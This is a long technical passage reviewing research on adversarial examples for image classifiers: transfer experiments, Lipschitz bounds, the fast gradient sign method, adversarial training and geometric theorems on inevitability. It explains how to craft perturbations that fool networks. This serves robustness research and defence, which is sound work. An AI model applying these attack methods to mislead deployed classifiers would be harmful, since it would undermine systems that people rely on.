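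In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues varied the training data by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained network A (100-100-10) and network B (123-456-10) on the first half, and network C (also 100-100-10) on the second. They then altered test images to fool each network and tested them on the other two. They repeated the test after lengthening every perturbation to 0.1 per pixel without changing its direction.

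| Made for | Shown to | Error at the smallest distortion (about 0.06) | Error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 26.2% | 98% |
| A | C | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | A | 6.25% | 96% |
| B | C | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | 8.2% | 50% |
| Gaussian noise | A, B and C | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

The smallest perturbation only just crosses the first network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary often lies a little further in the same direction. Making the perturbation about 1.7 times as long moves many more images across both boundaries. Random noise of the same length barely raises the networks' error rate above the 2% measured on unaltered test images.

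Some perturbations transfer between networks A and C, which share no training images, so overfitting to a particular set of images can't be the whole explanation. The training data do matter, however. Nearly every lengthened perturbation transfers between A and B, which have different layer sizes but the same training data, while fewer than half transfer between A and C, which have the same layer sizes but different data. With only three small networks, this evidence is suggestive at best, and both halves of the training data come from the same collection of digits.

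Szegedy and colleagues also tried an early form of adversarial training. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and continually replaced part of the pool. A 100-100-10 network trained this way had a test error below 1.2% on unmodified images, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They did not report whether this training made the network any harder to attack.

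### The Lipschitz bounds for AlexNet

To explain the instability, Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a perturbation. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant and applies the ReLU. The constant cancels when two outputs are compared, and the ReLU never moves two values further apart, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. Each layer can stretch the perturbation it receives from the layer before, so the product of the layers' bounds is an upper bound for the whole network.

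The bounds for the five convolutional layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and those for the three fully connected layers were 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is roughly 790,000.

A small product L would have proved that small perturbations can't change the prediction. Suppose the correct class leads by m = 10 and pixel values run from 0 to 1. If L is below about 2.8, the guaranteed radius, m/(√2·L), exceeds 2.5, which rules out perturbations of the length found for AlexNet. With L at 790,000, the radius is about 0.000009, hundreds of times smaller than one brightness step in a single pixel value. That is too small to be useful, but as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge, a large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist.

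The product is so loose because it is reached only if every layer stretches the same perturbation as much as it can. For example, a layer with two inputs might multiply the first by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

Later measurements found gaps of this kind in trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, but a search over a fine grid comes close when the network has only two inputs. For a four-layer network, the product of spectral norms was 33 and the grid search gave 6.6. For a ten-layer network, the figures were 19,248 and 17. Each extra layer can add to the overestimate. For a differently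 trained AlexNet, the product was 36 million, and their improved method reduced it only to 5.5 million. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still derives the product of spectral norms as the basic upper bound for a feedforward network.

In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) studied the convolutional layers of another trained AlexNet. The product for those layers was about 2,500, but the steepest slope they measured at any of 500 ImageNet photographs was 1.44. That is a lower limit on the true constant, since the slope could be steeper at some other input. They then moved 50 photographs in their steepest directions and flipped AlexNet's labels with changes of around 1% of the image's length, so producing an adversarial example did not require a slope anywhere near 2,500.

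They also compared a million random pairs of photographs. The largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.0073, about 1/200 of the steepest slope at a single photograph. A network can therefore look smooth from one photograph to another and still be steep in a few directions over short distances.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi objected to the Lipschitz argument in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), because the Lipschitz constant is a global property and the 2013 paper could only bound it from above. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that a small enough Lipschitz constant within a ball around the image rules out adversarial examples there, however steep the network is elsewhere.

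### In what sense does smoothness fail?

The networks compute continuous functions of their input because each layer is continuous, and the paper's finite Lipschitz bound also implies this. The abstract's description of their input-output mappings as "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent" is therefore wrong if taken literally. The predicted label does jump at a decision boundary, as it does for any classifier, including a kernel machine.

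Continuity guarantees a weak form of the smoothness assumption. If the correct class leads at a training image, it also leads throughout some ball around that image. The experiments show that this ball is too small. If a perturbation r reduces the margin from m to zero, the margin must fall at an average rate of at least m/‖r‖ along the way. For the 100-100-10 network, with ‖r‖ around 1.6, that is about 0.6 of the margin per unit of distance. Shalizi's heading for the result, that the classifier "isn't perceptually continuous", is more accurate than the abstract.

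Depth isn't necessary for this failure. The linear classifier with weak decay fell to 0% accuracy at an average distortion of 0.062, between the figures for the 100-100-10 and 200-200-10 networks. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so it is neither jagged nor discontinuous. Stronger weight decay raised the required distortion to 0.1 and then 0.14, but it also raised the test error from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%.

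Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, doubt that adversarial examples for linear classifiers and deep networks are the same phenomenon. The perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are plainly visible, and for a model that separates 3s from 7s they look roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. Those that fool deep networks on ImageNet look like faint noise. This is a good reason not to treat a linear digit classifier as a model of AlexNet. But it doesn't show that the vulnerability is linked to depth, because on MNIST the two-layer networks needed perturbations of about the same size as the linear one. The 2013 paper has no linear classifier for ImageNet, so it lacks the comparison that would settle the question.

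The 2013 experiments did not test a kernel machine, although the claim about smoothness contrasts deep networks with kernel methods. Shalizi noticed this in 2014 and suggested that someone try the same search for adversarial examples on a support vector machine.

### The conjecture about pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested how networks could do so well on test images even if nearly every image has an adversarial example close by. They proposed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability, so a test set almost never includes one, but that these pockets are densely scattered, like the rational numbers, so one lies near virtually every image. They added that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

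Tanay and Griffin turned the comparison into a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers, getting every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so testing the classifier on random numbers will almost surely reveal no errors. Yet every irrational number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so there are errors arbitrarily close to every correct answer. They then ask why training would give a deep network such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had offered only the networks' high non-linearity as an explanation.

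Adversarial examples for a continuous network can't be distributed exactly as the rational numbers are. Each correctly classified image has a ball around it that contains no adversarial examples, so they are not dense in the mathematical sense. An input that the network mislabels, with no tie for first place, also has a ball around it in which every input gets the same wrong label, so adversarial examples, unlike the rational numbers, fill some volume. The conjecture can hold only in a looser form, in which adversarial examples occupy small, scattered regions instead of single points.

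Tabacof and Valle tested how small those regions are. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two for MNIST and one for ImageNet, then added random noise to each image 100 times and recorded the new labels. The adversarial regions were large enough that moving an image completely out of one took considerably stronger noise than the perturbation that had put it there. The regions around the original images were even more stable.

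The transfer results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. If each network had its own pockets, a lengthened perturbation made for network A should not have fooled network C 43% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the idea a year later, arguing that adversarial examples fill broad regions because networks behave too linearly. By 2018, *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* listed contiguity and high dimensionality as known properties of adversarial regions. It kept the conjecture's other claim, that these regions lie close to the data but rarely contain natural images.

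## First explanation: networks are too linear

If adversarial examples fill broad regions instead of scattered pockets, a network doesn't need to be jagged to have them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that even an ordinary weighted sum has adversarial examples if it has enough terms. This reversed the 2013 guess that they arise because deep networks are too non-linear.

### Many small changes, one large sum

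In this example, a linear classifier's output f(x) = w·x + b is the correct class's score minus a rival class's score. The dot product w·x multiplies each pixel value by its weight and adds up the results. Adding a perturbation η to the input therefore changes the score difference by w·η = Σ wᵢηᵢ.

Suppose an attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε. To reduce the lead as much as possible, the attacker lowers every pixel value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every pixel value that has a negative weight by ε. Each pixel value then contributes ε|wᵢ| to the drop. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the total shift is

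ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · m · n.

The ℓ∞ norm of this perturbation is ε however many pixels the image has, but the shift grows with n. A 224 by 224 colour image has n = 150,528, so with the panda's ε of 0.007 and a mean absolute weight of 0.01, the shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5.

If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel. When all the weights have size m, each pixel value adds or subtracts εm with equal probability. The sum then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

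ε · m · √n ≈ 0.007 × 0.01 × 388 ≈ 0.03.

Both perturbations change every pixel value by 0.007, so they have the same size in every norm, but the aligned one is √n, or 388, times as effective. If the correct class leads by 5, the aligned perturbation turns that lead into a deficit of 5.5, while the random one leaves it between about 4.9 and 5.1, so only the aligned one changes the prediction. Typical noise would have to change each pixel value by 2.7 to have the same effect as the aligned perturbation, which is impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

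Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography". Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside a picture. A linear model responds to whatever matches its weights, even if other signals in the picture are much stronger. They considered it irrational for a model to respond to changes too small for an image file to store.

### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks aren't linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. A ReLU is linear on each side of its kink. A maxout unit, which Goodfellow and colleagues used in most of their experiments, outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even networks with S-shaped units train best when the units stay in the middle of the S, where the curve is almost straight. If the whole network is also close to linear around an image, an attack designed for a linear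 model should work on the network too.

To derive the attack, replace the loss L with its linear approximation at the image:

L(θ, x + η, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + η · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y).

The input gradient now plays the part of the weights w. With every change limited to ε, the dot product is largest when each entry of η has the full size ε and the same sign as the matching entry of the gradient:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

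This is the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient once and takes one step, whereas the 2013 search solved a long optimisation problem for each image. For a linear classifier with two classes, the method increases the loss as much as the size limit on the perturbation allows. For a deep network, its success depends on how well the linear approximation holds, so the attack also tests the linearity explanation.

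| Model | Data | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

An ε of 0.25 is about 64 brightness steps out of 255, so these MNIST perturbations are plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended using perturbations this large by arguing that each MNIST pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. The CIFAR-10 ε isn't comparable with one measured in raw pixel values, because they rescaled the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

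Goodfellow and colleagues also tracked the maxout network's ten class scores for one image of a 4 as they varied the perturbation size ε. The scores rose and fell in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. A linear score keeps growing with distance from the data, so a linear model should give confident answers to meaningless inputs. When they fed the maxout network pure Gaussian noise, it assigned more than 50% probability to some digit in 98.35% of cases.

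### Remedies that failed and one that helped

The method's speed made it practical to test possible defences. Each defence below targets a different suspected cause. All error rates are for MNIST at ε = 0.25, where the undefended maxout network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples.

Training on noisy images barely helped against adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues randomly added or subtracted 0.25 at each pixel during training, the error on adversarial examples was 86.2%. It was 90.4% when they drew the noise uniformly from between −0.25 and 0.25. As the dot-product calculation shows, random noise almost never points in a harmful direction, so this training rarely exposes the network to harmful perturbations.

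They then trained twelve maxout networks from different random starts and averaged their predictions. The error was 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and still 87.9% when it targeted only one member. Averaging should have lowered these rates much more if adversarial examples came from quirks of individual networks. Under the linear explanation, averaging should help little, because an average of linear functions with similar weights is another linear function with similar weights.

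A third hypothesis was that networks are vulnerable because training them only to separate classes doesn't teach them what a real digit looks like. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that learns the distribution of the images as well as their labels. It misclassified 0.88% of normal digits and 97.5% of the altered ones. Generative training alone is therefore not enough to make a model resistant to altered digits, though another kind of generative model might do better.

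Penalising large weights looks like the natural remedy, since the shift is ε · Σ|wᵢ|. But in a two-class linear model with labels of ±1, the loss under the worst perturbation is

log(1 + exp(ε · Σ|wᵢ| − y(w·x + b))).

The weight penalty appears inside the exponential, so its effect fades once the model classifies an example with a large margin. Ordinary weight decay adds the penalty outside the loss, where it never fades. In the maxout network, a first-layer coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of ε, was still strong enough to keep the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to learn but didn't improve its accuracy on new digits.

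Adversarial training worked much better. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on its perturbed version. The error under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its wrong predictions was still 81.4%. The test used a single-step attack, so it doesn't show how well the network would resist a multi-step one.

This success also supports Goodfellow and colleagues' defence of deep networks. They thought it misguided to blame depth for adversarial examples, because only a model with hidden layers can represent a robust solution. A network with one large enough hidden layer can keep its output constant around every training image and still give different images different labels, which a linear classifier can't do.

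### Shared directions and transfer

The linear explanation also accounts for transfer between networks. To fool a second network, a perturbation only has to be long enough and have a positive dot product with that network's input gradient, rather than reach a particular point. If two networks have learned similar weights, a perturbation aligned with one network's gradient is partly aligned with the other's.

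Different networks also tend to give an adversarial example the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this happens because the networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier's weights should change little from one training subset to another, since otherwise it would not generalise.

To test this, they altered MNIST digits so that a maxout network misclassified them, then ran two other models on the same images: a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond to how close an input is to a stored centre. The softmax classifier gave the maxout network's wrong label 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Much of that gap comes from the models' different error rates. Among images that both models in a pair misclassified, the softmax classifier gave the same label as the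 maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

The 30-point gap suggests that the maxout network's mistakes resemble a linear model's. But 54.3% is also far above the 11% expected from guessing uniformly among the nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues took this agreement as a sign that the RBF network is partly linear too. It could equally arise because some digits look alike, so any model pushed away from a 4 might predict 9. They acknowledged that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

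Shared directions are harder to find in networks trained on ImageNet. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared the input gradients of five such networks on 100 photographs and found them almost at right angles. They concluded that the account of transfer through aligned weights does not hold for these models. Yet perturbations made for one network did transfer, causing error rates of 61% to 95% in the others. When two networks were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 12% to 40% of the time, out of 999 possible wrong labels.

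A weaker form of the account could still be true despite this result, because gradients "almost at right angles" in 150,528 dimensions can be much more closely aligned than random directions, which typically have a cosine of about 0.003. If two gradients had a cosine of 0.05, a perturbation along one would affect the other network at a twentieth of the full rate, and making the perturbation twenty times as long would compensate. Liu and colleagues' results are roughly consistent with this. Their perturbations with a root-mean-square change below 2 brightness steps fooled the network they were designed for but transferred poorly, and the high error rates came from changes of about 23 steps.

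Over such distances, however, the networks didn't behave linearly. As Liu and colleagues moved one photograph along the gradient of VGG-16, another network, ResNet-152, switched between wrong and right answers several times. Moving a photograph the opposite way also reached a decision boundary much sooner than moving it in a random direction, whereas a linear model should have become ever more confident in the correct label.

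Adversarial examples could transfer between models with similar decision boundaries, even if the models' gradients differ. In the plane that Liu and colleagues plotted, the boundaries of all five networks lay close together. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that, for MNIST models, the distance between two models' boundaries was smaller in several directions than the distance from the data to either boundary. A perturbation that crosses one boundary is then likely to cross the other.

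Still, gradient directions matter. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) describes how to train a network so that its input gradients are at right angles to those of a reference network. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, attacks transferred less between the networks as their gradients became less alike. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers deliberately changed the alignment.

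### Is high dimension enough?

Tanay and Griffin object that the dot-product argument counts only half of what grows with dimension. The shift ε · m · n increases with the number of pixels, but so does the score w·x, if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio between them then stays constant. For a linear classifier, the smallest ε that reaches the decision boundary is

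ε* = |w·x + b| / Σ|wᵢ|,

and a shift of 10.5 is large or small only in comparison with the lead it has to overcome.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, filling in the new pixels by interpolation. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Flipping its predictions for 99% of the test digits required perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both correspond to a root-mean-square change of 0.16 per pixel. The large images had 51 times as many dimensions, but their perturbations were no harder to see.

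Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear support vector machine learns to ignore the left half and give equal weight to every pixel on the right. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, changing 5,000 pixel values by 0.5 each. The result also looks halfway between the classes to a person, even though the input has 10,000 dimensions.

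A defender of the linear explanation could reply that Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples in high dimensions. Interpolation also increases the evidence for the right answer, so the lead grows along with Σ|wᵢ|. If most of the added pixels contained little information about the class and the classifier still gave them small weights, Σ|wᵢ| would grow without increasing the lead, and ε* would fall. But even then, linearity and dimension only make adversarial examples possible, and something else has to explain why a trained classifier puts so much weight where it gains so little. Tanay and Griffin propose that training tilts the decision boundary until it lies close to the data.

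Dimension has the predicted effect when the image stays the same and only the number of pixel values the attacker can change varies. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) let PGD alter only a random subset of the pixel values. In a linear model, changing d of the n values shifts the output by about ε · m · d. The success of an ℓ∞ attack should then depend only on ε · d/n, so that changing half the values by up to 8/255 works as well as changing all of them by up to 4/255. For the ℓ2 norm, the same reasoning gives ε · √(d/n).

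Godfrey and colleagues measured attack success rates for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When they plotted these rates against the predicted quantity, the curves for different subset sizes nearly coincided. This is good evidence that many small contributions add up in deep networks much as they do in a dot product. It doesn't favor the linear explanation over others, because other analyses predict the same ℓ2 scaling, including one that allows for curved decision boundaries. The result also doesn't show that the first gradient stays accurate over the whole distance, because PGD recomputes the gradient at every step.

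### How far the linear approximation holds

A ReLU network is exactly linear within each region of inputs that activates the same set of units, and its slope changes at the boundaries between regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every such change along a straight line. They applied it to MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, along the line between an image and its fast gradient sign version. The line crossed many linear regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, the median ratio between the two counts was 1.36.

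Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that this falsified the assumption behind the linear explanation. They recognised, however, that the argument does not need exact linearity, since neighbouring regions could have almost the same slope. So they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average difference of more than 250%.

Even this doesn't settle the matter. The change in a score f along the perturbation is

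f(x + η) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + tη) · η dt,

so only the part of the gradient that points along η counts. Suppose the gradient gains a new component 2.5 times as long as the original gradient but at right angles to η. The gradient has then changed by 250%, and the score still moves exactly as predicted. For the attack to succeed, the gradient at the image has to remain informative about which way the score will move, on average, over a short distance. It doesn't have to stay constant.

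*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) reported an early test in which networks were at best locally linear. Assuming that a network is linear only near images with recognised objects was far more accurate than assuming that it is linear everywhere. As the perturbations grew, their effect stopped growing in proportion, because more ReLUs returned zero.

*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements, which are for image encoders. An encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into a list of features, from which a final layer computes the scores. The experiments moved 1,000 ImageNet photographs in various directions and recorded how far each photograph moved before the encoder's response differed from the linear prediction by more than 10%, in size or direction. In random directions, the median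 distance ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels across seven trained encoders, where one grey level is a root-mean-square change of one brightness step. For six of the seven, rounding a photograph to 8 bits moves it further than the encoder's median distance.

The linear prediction failed even sooner in the direction to which each encoder was most sensitive. For a perturbation of about one grey level, the length of the response was at most 18% of the predicted length. In random directions, the response at first exceeded the prediction. A chosen direction therefore has less advantage over noise than a purely linear calculation suggests.

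These results would refute the explanation if it required exact linearity, since even the panda perturbation is about one brightness step per pixel value. But Szymkowiak and colleagues also measured whether the gradient still pointed the right way in ODIN, a method for detecting images unlike the training data that takes the same kind of step as the fast gradient sign method. ODIN's step of 0.357 grey levels changed the network's confidence score by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount, but in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images. A similar shortfall in the dot-product example would reduce the shift from 10.5 to between 3.3 and 6.7, still more than a hundred times the effect of random signs.

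The DeepFool search shows the same pattern. If its linear approximation to the network were exact, its first step would change every label. In four ImageNet classifiers, the first step changed only 8.5% to 39.4% of labels, although it moved the score difference by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. The remaining images needed more steps, typically three or four in total when the first step was more than ten times as long as the linear range. Attacks that recompute the gradient do better than a single step because the gradient gives a good direction but predicts the required distance poorly.

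### Steepness rather than straightness

If networks were vulnerable because they are too linear, making them less linear should make them more robust. But the evidence from adversarial training mostly suggests that more robust networks are more linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attack crossed up to five times fewer linear regions for the same change in input. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that adversarial training with ℓ∞ budgets up to 4/255 made the linear range two to three times as long, but in a network trained at 8/255 it was shorter than normal.

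With ℓ2 budgets, adversarial training left the linear range almost unchanged, at 0.20 to 0.23 grey levels, but reduced the slope. The squared response that the gradient predicts for a random direction was about 1,700 times smaller in the network trained with the largest budget than in the one trained without attacks, so the predicted response was about 41 times smaller.

Some defences now reward linearity directly. *SORA* (2026) describes one called ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024. It picks two random points a and b within the perturbation budget around an image, and a third point c on the line between them, a fraction α of the way from a to b. If the loss were linear, its value at c would be the matching weighted average of its values at a and b, so ELLE adds the squared difference to the training objective:

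| L(c) − (1 − α) · L(a) − α · L(b) |².

ELLE counteracts catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on single-step attacks resists those attacks but remains vulnerable to multi-step ones. When the loss is curved, a single step can miss the worst perturbation, and training can lower the loss by bending the surface around that step. ELLE keeps the loss close to linear, so the single step lands near the worst perturbation and training has to reduce the slope.

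## Second explanation: decision boundaries lie close to the data in high dimensions

Lowering a network's slope helps because it moves the decision boundary away from the images. Tanay and Griffin argue that ordinary training leaves the boundary close to them because images hardly vary in some directions, and the boundary can lean along such a direction with almost no loss of accuracy. Other researchers attribute the closeness to high-dimensional geometry, in which a classifier that makes even a few errors can have a misclassified input close to almost every other input. A leaning boundary could be corrected, but if the geometric argument applied to photographs, adversarial examples would be hard to avoid for any classifier.

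### A boundary that leans

Suppose an image has only two numbers, x and z. x is close to −1 in one class and +1 in the other, while z stays between −0.001 and 0.001 in both. The boundary x = 0 separates the classes and is a distance of 1 from a typical image.

The boundary x + 100z = 0 separates them just as well, because 100z is never larger than 0.1 and so can't change the sign of the sum. But the distance from the point (1, 0) to this line is 1/√(1 + 100²), or about 0.01. Lowering z by slightly more than that flips the label. Testing wouldn't reveal the problem, since no test image has a z that far from zero. With two numbers, random noise would also easily push a point across this boundary. In thousands of dimensions it rarely does, because little of the noise falls along any one direction.

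Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect of tilting the decision boundary when the data follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 along x and one millionth along z. Increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

To measure the lean of real classifiers, they used the deviation angle, which is the angle between a classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest centroid classifier. The nearest centroid classifier picks the class whose average image is closer. For linear support vector machines separating MNIST 3s from 7s, the deviation angle rose from about 4° under strong regularisation to 83° under weak regularisation. The test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. With weaker regularisation, the training error approached zero, the test error rose, and the weights shifted towards directions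 in which the digits hardly vary. The perturbations then looked like faint noise, as they do for ImageNet networks, rather than the difference between a 3 and a 7.

Tanay and Griffin produced the same change in their artificial problem with black and white half-images, where a linear classifier had no adversarial examples. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. The boundary of a support vector machine then leaned by 3° if the machine could leave some training images misclassified, and by 87° if it had to fit every image. With the 87° lean, barely visible changes to an image flipped its label. In these linear cases, overfitting causes the boundary to lean.

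Rescaling the inputs can also bring the decision boundary close to the data. Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, which magnifies the directions that had almost none. A support vector machine trained on whitened digits had a test error of 1.5%, but a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to flip its prediction for a digit.

Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks overfit in a similar, non-linear way, but they didn't test any. The 2013 transfer results count against this, since some perturbations transferred between networks that shared no training images. A weaker version of the idea, which avoids this objection, is that the boundary can lean even in a network that doesn't overfit, because the data barely constrain it in directions where they hardly vary. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that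 adversarial training works by removing this lean.

### Two spheres

The geometric argument starts with a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The point's squared coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.045 for n = 500. Nearly the whole surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. For n = 500, a polar cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches down to a height of 0.104, so a typical point is only about 0.1 away from the cap. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

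In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied a problem in which every quantity is known. One class is a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other is a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet PGD, restricted to the inner sphere, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

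They also proved a limit that applies to any model. If a model misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A polar cap reaches this limit, because it is the shape that keeps a given amount of error as far as possible from everything else. With n = 500 and μ = 1%, the limit is 0.104. Doubling it requires cutting the error rate to less than two in a million.

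Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three kinds, including one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the nearest error was about as far away as that rate allowed. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies a related inequality to networks with random weights.

The limit disappears if the error rate is exactly zero, which a model can achieve on the spheres. One of the three kinds of network squares its hidden units, so its boundary is always an ellipsoid, which fits between the spheres if 500 coefficients are all in the correct range. With an unlimited supply of training points, all 500 were in that range and there were no adversarial examples. With a million training points, most were outside it, although the network again made no errors on 20 million test points.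 Errors also appeared within 1,000 steps when training started from a perfect solution, as the average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose.

This problem also shows how little the smoothness assumption can help in high dimensions. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so a shift smaller than that never moves a point to the other class. But a point on the outer sphere is typically 1.84 from a random point on the same sphere and only 1.64 from a random point on the inner one. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example therefore misclassifies points on the outer sphere. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out this failure and describes a different method that produces a robust classifier for the spheres.

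With real images, errors can lie much farther from the data. MNIST digits vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most others, so errors can lie far away along one of the directions with high variation. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors like this that contained 1% of the digits and was at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. So on MNIST, the error rate does not force the errors to be as close as they are.

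### A theorem about any classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a more general result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which are points in an n-dimensional cube. It makes two assumptions:

- The images of class c have a probability density that never exceeds some number U. Images spread evenly over the whole cube have U = 1, and the more tightly they cluster, the larger U is.
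- The classifier gives every point in the cube a label, and gives label c to at most half of the cube's volume.

Then a random image of class c is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

The proof uses the same kind of geometry as the spheres example. The points with other labels fill at least half the cube, and in high dimensions almost every point in the cube is close to any set that large.

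With U = 1 and the usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 0.5, the exponential is 0.208, the fraction is 0.066 and the probability is at least 93%. With ε = 1 it is at least 99.97%. For comparison, two random points in the 3,072-dimensional cube are about 22.6 apart. The formula doesn't contain n, but distances within the cube grow with n, so a fixed ε becomes smaller relative to them.

However, U = 1 describes images of pure static. If the pixel values of a class are still independent but each is confined to half of its range, the density is 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches 18.4, almost 37 times the budget. Photographs cluster far more tightly, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If they lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, U is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply unless one first thickens the surface with noise. The theorem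 is also weak for the ℓ∞ norm, where the same formula gives a negative lower bound on the probability at ε = 8/255, even for static.

The number of pixels doesn't determine robustness by itself either. Tanay and Griffin had found this for a linear classifier on enlarged MNIST digits, and Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging the digits doesn't change the robustness limit that applies to every classifier, if the limit is measured relative to the length of the image. They then compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 dimensions) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 dimensions). Classifiers for the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Photographs vary in more ways than digits do, so their U is smaller. Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title "ill-posed", because every problem has some limit on robustness and its size depends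 on the data, the attacker and the norm.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made a more realistic assumption about images. They suppose that a generator turns d random normal numbers into an image and has Lipschitz constant L. If no class covers more than half of the images, the share that any classifier can be made to relabel with a perturbation of length η is at least

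1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L this is 83%. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as the generator's inputs, that length is about √d. With L = 1, a perturbation of 2 is 20% of an image's length when d = 100, but 2% when d = 10,000.

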